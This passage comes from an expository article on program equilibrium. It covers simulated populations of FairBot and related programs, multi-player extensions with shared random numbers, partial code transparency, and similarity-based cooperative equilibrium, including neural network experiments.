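| Ten: two "troll" programs added | 97.5% |
| Twelve: CIMCIC and its mirror image DIMDID also added | 100% |
| The original eight, if short consistency proofs exist | 95.9% |

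One of the trolls causes the failures in the set of ten. It defects against FairBot and cooperates with every other program, even DefectBot, so DefectBots score higher against it than FairBots do. If FairBots become rare among DefectBots and OBots, they gain only when they meet one another, and their recovery is extremely slow. In 23 of the 1,000 runs, the population was still defecting when the simulation stopped. Adding CIMCIC solved the problem, because it cooperates with FairBot and the troll cooperates with it.

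These results count against the claim that such populations naturally end up in universal defection. Every run started with DefectBots and plenty of programs for them to exploit, yet the DefectBots nearly always lost.

But the simulations don't test the drift itself. They have no mutation or chance, so once the survivors all earn 3, their shares stop changing. In a real population, the shares would keep changing at random. For example, in a final population of 50% CooperateBots, 30% TitForTatBots and 20% FairBots, an OBot that joined would earn 2.9 and die out. If a quarter of the FairBots happened to become TitForTatBots, an OBot would earn 3.05 and spread. Nothing would push the shares back before that point, because the surviving programs all earn the same.

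The populations also contained no PrudentBots or CliqueBots, so the study doesn't show how FairBot's loose equilibrium compares with CliqueBot's strict one, but the payoffs give a rough idea. Suppose a share q of the population uses identical CliqueBots, a share c uses CooperateBot and the rest use FairBot. CliqueBots earn 1 + 2q + 3c and FairBots earn 3 − 2q, so CliqueBots do better when 4q + 3c is more than 2. Without any CooperateBots, they must make up more than half of the population. If half of the population has drifted to CooperateBot, that threshold falls to an eighth. If CliqueBots take over, everybody cooperates again, and neither FairBot nor CooperateBot can drift back in.

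## Does the test work with more players, more options or a partial view of the code?

The conduct test is easy to state in the Prisoner's Dilemma because there is only one opponent, it has only one cooperative action, and its code is open to inspection. The test gets harder to apply when any of these features is missing.

The identity test works in any game with open code, because Tennenholtz's *folk theorem* for programs that compare texts covers any number of players and actions. In Cooper and colleagues' terms, the payoffs only have to be *feasible*, meaning the players can produce them on average by acting independently, and *individually rational*, meaning no player gets less than their *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the others can force on them.

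With more than two players, each submits a program that compares the other programs' texts with the agreed ones. If they all match, the program plays its agreed part. Otherwise, it helps punish the player whose text differs, whom the comparison always identifies.

### A third player

Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cooperator adds 1 point to everybody's score, including their own, and each defector keeps 2 points instead. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 4.

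Proof-based programs can cooperate in this game. Suppose each program cooperates if it proves that both others cooperate, and otherwise defects. A proof that all three cooperate would lead each program to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem all three do. If one player switches to DefectBot, the other two programs' proof searches fail, so they defect and that player earns 2 instead of 3. The same argument works for any number of players.

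Simulation is harder to extend. With n players, the obvious version of ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs all n − 1 opponents. Let L be the average number of runs it takes to get an answer, counting the first. Then

L = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − ε)L.

This has a finite solution only if (n − 1)(1 − ε) is below 1. With two players, any ε above zero works. With three players, ε must be above 1/2, and with eleven it must be above 0.9.

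Such a high ε leaves defectors almost unpunished. In the three-player game and its larger versions, DefectBot gains 1 point by defecting and loses 1 point for each of the other n − 1 players that defects in response, which each does with probability 1 − ε. So DefectBot does better than a cooperator unless (n − 1)(1 − ε) is at least 1, which is exactly when the average number of runs is infinite. For example, three players with ε = 0.6 need only five runs on average, but DefectBot earns 3.2 points. With ε = 0.4, DefectBot earns only 2.8, but three copies of the program have at most a two-thirds chance of getting an answer from any one simulation.

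In this game, the program can avoid the problem by running one opponent at random and copying its move. If ε is 0.1, it runs DefectBot 45% of the time and the third player another 45%, and the third player may itself end up copying DefectBot. The program and the third player therefore each defect about 82% of the time, and DefectBot earns 2.36. Cooper and colleagues show that cooperation is an equilibrium here for any ε up to 1/3.

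Copying a random opponent is enough because any defection hurts everybody, so it doesn't matter who defected first. The same paper describes another game in which the programs need to know who defected. Players 2 and 3 can each give every player 3 points or take 8 points for themselves. Player 1 produces nothing but can move 3 points between players 2 and 3 in either direction. If nobody defects or moves points, everyone gets 6.

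If player 2 defects alone, player 2 gets 11. If player 1 then takes away 3 points, or player 3 defects in return, player 2 still has 8. If both happen, player 2 has 5.

Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected first, or may be responding to a defection by player 3 in a deeper simulation. If player 1 wrongly blames player 2 and takes the points from it, player 3 gets 11 for having defected first. Player 1 therefore needs to know why an opponent defects as well as whether it does.

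### Making every simulation stop together

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having the programs read the same list of random numbers. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04 and ε is 0.1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below 0.1. Here there are three, so it imagines that three rounds of a repeated game have already taken place, and reconstructs them:

1. It runs all the programs, including itself, with the first three numbers removed. They see 0.04 and act without running anything. This is round 1.
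2. It runs them with the first two numbers removed. They see 0.81 and then 0.04, so they reconstruct round 1 and respond to it. This is round 2.
3. It runs them with only the first number removed, which gives round 3.
4. It chooses its real action in response to all three rounds.

Every chain of simulations ends at 0.04, no matter how many opponents each program simulates. The history also shows who defected first, so player 1 can punish the right player.

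Most of the runs are repeats. With three players and ten imagined rounds, a program would make over a million runs, but only 31 of them are different. If the program stores each answer and reuses it, its average running time is finite and grows only polynomially as ε gets smaller.

With this method, Cooper and colleagues recover the folk theorem for simulation. Programs that share random numbers can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff. They can use the shared numbers to coordinate a lottery between outcomes, which players who randomise independently can't do.

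In their interview, Filan objects that the programs now have to share a public source of random numbers and a way of counting rounds. Oesterheld accepts that this is a drawback his original two-player program doesn't have. Programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, but they no longer correspond to players in one repeated game, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The programs must also punish any program that uses private random numbers, and recognise when another program is only carrying out such a punishment. So the players have to agree on a protocol, although, unlike users of CliqueBot, they can each write their own code for it.

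### Three pirates without a shared coin

If there is no shared list, each program has to run the others on its own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show what goes wrong with a story about three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- A pirate who defects runs off with 14, and anyone who didn't defect gets nothing. At most two defectors can get away with 14 each.
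- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and each pirate ends up with 9. One pirate's lawyer can't stop a defector.

The identity test sustains full cooperation. If one pirate submits the wrong text, the other two hire lawyers and that pirate gets 9 instead of 10. A proof-based program can do the same by hiring a lawyer unless it proves that the other two cooperate whatever their random numbers are.

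Simulation with private random numbers fails. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Pirates 2 and 3 each run pirate 1's program on their own random numbers, so each sees a defection at most three times in four. What they see is independent of what pirate 1 really does, and of what the other pirate sees. If both respond to a defection by hiring a lawyer, pirate 1 does as follows:

| Pirate 1's real action | Both others hire lawyers (9 in 16) | Otherwise (7 in 16) | Average |
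|---|---|---|---|
| **Defects (3 in 4)** | 9 | 14 | 11.19 |
| **Cooperates (1 in 4)** | 9 | 10 | 9.44 |

Pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. Responding with defection doesn't help the others much, because pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no use of simulation can sustain full cooperation among these pirates without shared random numbers, as long as the programs don't punish one another by refusing to halt. Unlike a proof, which covers every set of random numbers, a simulation shows what pirate 1 does for only one.

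Private random numbers are enough if the game is *additively separable*, meaning that each player's action adds a fixed amount to every player's score, regardless of what the others do. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games that doesn't need a shared list. It covers the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either takes 1 point or gives the other 3. It also covers the game in which player 1 moves points between the others, where cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. Each punisher inflicts a separate loss, so they don't all have to notice the same defection, whereas the pirates' punishment works only if two of them hire lawyers at once.

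If a game isn't additively separable, the test can reward cheating even with two players. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 or keep everything. Player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2 returns $4 only 75% of the time, it receives the $6 in 75% of games and keeps an average of $3 in those games. That comes to $2.25 per game, compared with $2 if player 2 always returns $4.

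Player 1 can prevent this by running player 2's program twice, with separate random numbers, and sending the money only if it returns $4 both times. A player 2 who cheats a quarter of the time then averages about $1.69, and always returning $4 becomes the best policy. The two runs don't start an endless chain of simulations, because player 2's program returns the money without running any other program.

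### More than one way to cooperate

Cooper and colleagues also consider a version in which a greedy player 2 returns $2 and keeps $4. Player 1 does at least as well by sending the money as by keeping it if player 2 is greedy at most half the time. The possible deals therefore range from $4 for player 1 and $2 for player 2 to $3 each. "Cooperates with me" no longer identifies a single deal.

Suppose player 1's program accepts an opponent that is greedy up to 20% of the time, but player 2's program is greedy 30% of the time. Player 1 refuses to send the money and gets $3, while player 2 gets nothing. They could have had $3.40 and $2.60. Both players wrote programs that would accept a deal, but they chose different deals.

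The programs also have to detect how often player 2 is greedy, which they can't tell from a single simulation. Over the imagined rounds, player 2's program can alternate between being greedy and being fair, and player 1's program can check the history for this pattern. Cooper and colleagues show that their programs can sustain a roughly even split this way, which Oesterheld's original program could not do. But the players still have to choose the same pattern.

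The folk theorem doesn't help them choose, because it implies that all of these deals are equilibria. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists the large number of equilibria as one of the main obstacles to cooperation between fully transparent programs. Oesterheld tells Filan that it is unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent who defects 5% more than expected. He expects that in practice, players will aim for different compromises and punish each other a little.

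Programs can run into difficulties even when the players agree on which outcomes are better. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, called encroachment, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 encroaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
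| **Player 1 encroaches** | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, a player gains one point by moving from cooperation to defection and another by moving from defection to encroachment, so encroachment is now the dominant action. Mutual defection becomes partly cooperative, since both players prefer it to mutual encroachment.

FairBot's default of defecting is no longer safe in this game. Against a program that always encroaches, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation, so it defects and gets −1. It would have got 0 by encroaching.

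Critch and colleagues propose a program called CDEBot, which cooperates if it can prove that both players will cooperate. Otherwise, it defects if it can prove that both will defect. If it can prove neither, it encroaches. They want it to reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and mutual defection with EUPOD, a program that encroaches unless it proves that its opponent defects. They leave open how to build such a program with a limited proof budget.

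CDEBot defects only after its search for mutual cooperation has failed, so EUPOD has to prove that this search fails in order to prove that CDEBot defects. FairBot faces the same obstacle against CupodTrollBot. Giving the later searches a much larger budget, as with PrudentBot's two searches, might avoid this problem for EUPOD.

CDEBot's list has an obvious order because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to mutual encroachment. But in the game with the $3, the two players would rank the possible deals in opposite orders.

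### When the opponent can hide its action

So far each program could read all of its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that get only partial information about their opponent's code. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be. These probabilities depend on the program the opponent submitted, but need not identify it.

They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program the player has submitted, another program exists that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, reading the code achieves nothing. The outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomises between programs are then exactly the non-random Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

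1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but player 1 could do better by taking a different action while player 2's action stayed the same.
2. Some other program takes that better action and looks the same to player 2's program.
3. If player 1 submits it, player 2's program receives the same information as before, so it acts as before.
4. Player 1 therefore gains by switching, which contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium.

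In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, even if only one player can deviate undetectably. By the steps above, that player defects in any such equilibrium. The other player then defects too, because cooperating would give it 0, while submitting DefectBot guarantees at least 1.

Which part of the code a player reveals matters more than how much. Player 1 learns nothing useful from reading all of player 2's program except the line that returns the action. But seeing just the one fact that would change if player 2 switched to defection may make cooperation possible.

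### How much does a program need to know?

Duclaux and colleagues measured the effect of partial information on the eight programs from their population study. Each program determines whether it would cooperate with each opponent it might be facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, which the researchers call its *caution*.

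For example, suppose FairBot assigns a 60% probability to its opponent being another FairBot, 30% to DefectBot and 10% to CooperateBot. It would cooperate with FairBot and CooperateBot, whose combined probability is 70%, so it cooperates if α is 0.5 and defects if α is 0.8. This rule makes FairBot exploitable, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

The researchers generated the probabilities in two ways, both of which give higher probabilities to programs more similar to the real opponent. One method measures similarity by counting how many of the eight programs two candidates treat differently, and the other by counting the edits needed to turn one candidate's code into the other's. To compare the methods, the researchers defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At 0 the information removes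 none of the uncertainty, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly.

They then tried levels of transparency in steps of 0.01. At each step they calculated all the equilibria and simulated populations in which successful programs spread. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution, α | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
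| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. Below them, almost all populations settled on mutual defection. The rest, in three narrow ranges of transparency, kept cycling between programs, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of matches.

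The thresholds at α = 0.5 are very low. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, and a transparency of 0.14 provides less than half a bit. At α = 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain. Until transparency is complete, all eight programs remain possible, including DefectBot, so FairBot never cooperates.

Whether information about code or behaviour was more useful depended on the level of caution. At low levels, programs needed less information if it was about code, but at 0.8 and 0.9 they needed less if it was about behaviour. With only eight programs, this may reflect which of them happen to have similar code.

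Cooperation fails below the thresholds because the eight programs only add up probabilities, and at low transparency the totals barely change when an opponent switches to DefectBot. The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain this failure. In both methods, the real opponent always gets the highest probability, so a program that knew this could identify its opponent even at very low transparency. Programs that made better use of the same information might therefore cooperate at lower transparency.

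The results also assume that FairBot can't prove in time that certain other searches fail. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, so it becomes possible, then impossible, then possible again as transparency rises.

### Cooperating with whoever is similar enough

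A program doesn't need to rely on similarity if it can read its opponent's code, but otherwise it may have little other information to use. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies players whose programs see only one number, a score for how differently the two programs make the current decision. A trusted mediator might supply the score, or the programs might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

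In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the score it receives is at or below that threshold. The score is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, which each program draws separately. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the difference is 0.25. The first program cooperates if its random number is at most 0.25, so it cooperates a quarter of the time. The second cooperates half of the time.

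If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation is worth 3, this is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 0.9:

1. The difference between the programs rises from 0 to 0.1.
2. Player 1's program now cooperates only if its random number is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time. This gains player 1 an average of 0.2 points.
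3. Player 2's program cooperates if its random number is at most 0.9, so it defects 10% of the time. This costs player 1 an average of 0.3 points.
4. Player 1 ends up with 2.9 points instead of 3.

Player 2's program reacts only to the difference between the players and never predicts what player 1 will do, but player 1 can't defect more often without increasing that difference.

This deterrent is weaker than FairBot's because player 2 defects only half as often as player 1 does. It works only if a player gains at least twice as much from receiving cooperation as it gives up by cooperating. In the table used earlier, this ratio is 3. If it were 1.5, player 1 would gain by lowering the threshold, but two FairBots would still be in equilibrium.

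In this example, likeness also prevents the drift towards CooperateBot that FairBot allows. A player who raises the threshold to 1.1 cooperates just as before, but the opponent starts to defect 10% of the time. Any threshold other than 1 lowers the player's payoff, so the equilibrium is strict, like CliqueBot's, but it is much more forgiving because a small difference causes only a little defection.

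Any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both players choose it, not just a threshold of 1. For example, if both choose 0.5, they cooperate half of the time and earn 2 each. It is also an equilibrium for both thresholds to be 0 or below, in which case both programs always defect.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves a folk theorem. For any individually rational outcome of a two-player game, some way of scoring the programs makes that outcome an equilibrium. These are the same outcomes that full transparency allows. A score with only two values is enough, but the one used in the proof depends on the outcome. It is 0 if the players submit two particular programs and 1 if either submits anything else, so in effect the identity test is built into the score. If the score is the same for every pair of programs, the only equilibria are those of the original game.

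More natural scores help with the bargaining problem. Suppose the game is symmetric and additively separable, as the Prisoner's Dilemma is. Suppose also that the score treats the players alike, that copies get the lowest scores, and that a high score reveals little about the opponent. Then both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could do better by copying the other player's program. Open code also allows unequal outcomes.

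The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They made cooperating harder by requiring each network to approximate a complicated function, and they gave each network a noisy score of how much the two networks' outputs differed. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. Each player received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected.

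In all 26 runs that started from random settings, the networks generally learned to defect. Cooperating with similar opponents raises a network's payoff only if the opponent already does the same, so neither network gained by starting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. The networks partially cooperated by the end of 26 of these runs. The average payoff across the 28 was about −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

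The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training but soon lost some of that cooperation when they adjusted to each other. The researchers warn that learning to tell copies from random networks may not prepare a network for an opponent trained to exploit it. A similarity score protects a player only if defecting changes the opponent's score. If a program that always defects could get the same score as a copy, its owner could use it without being detected, and cooperation would collapse.
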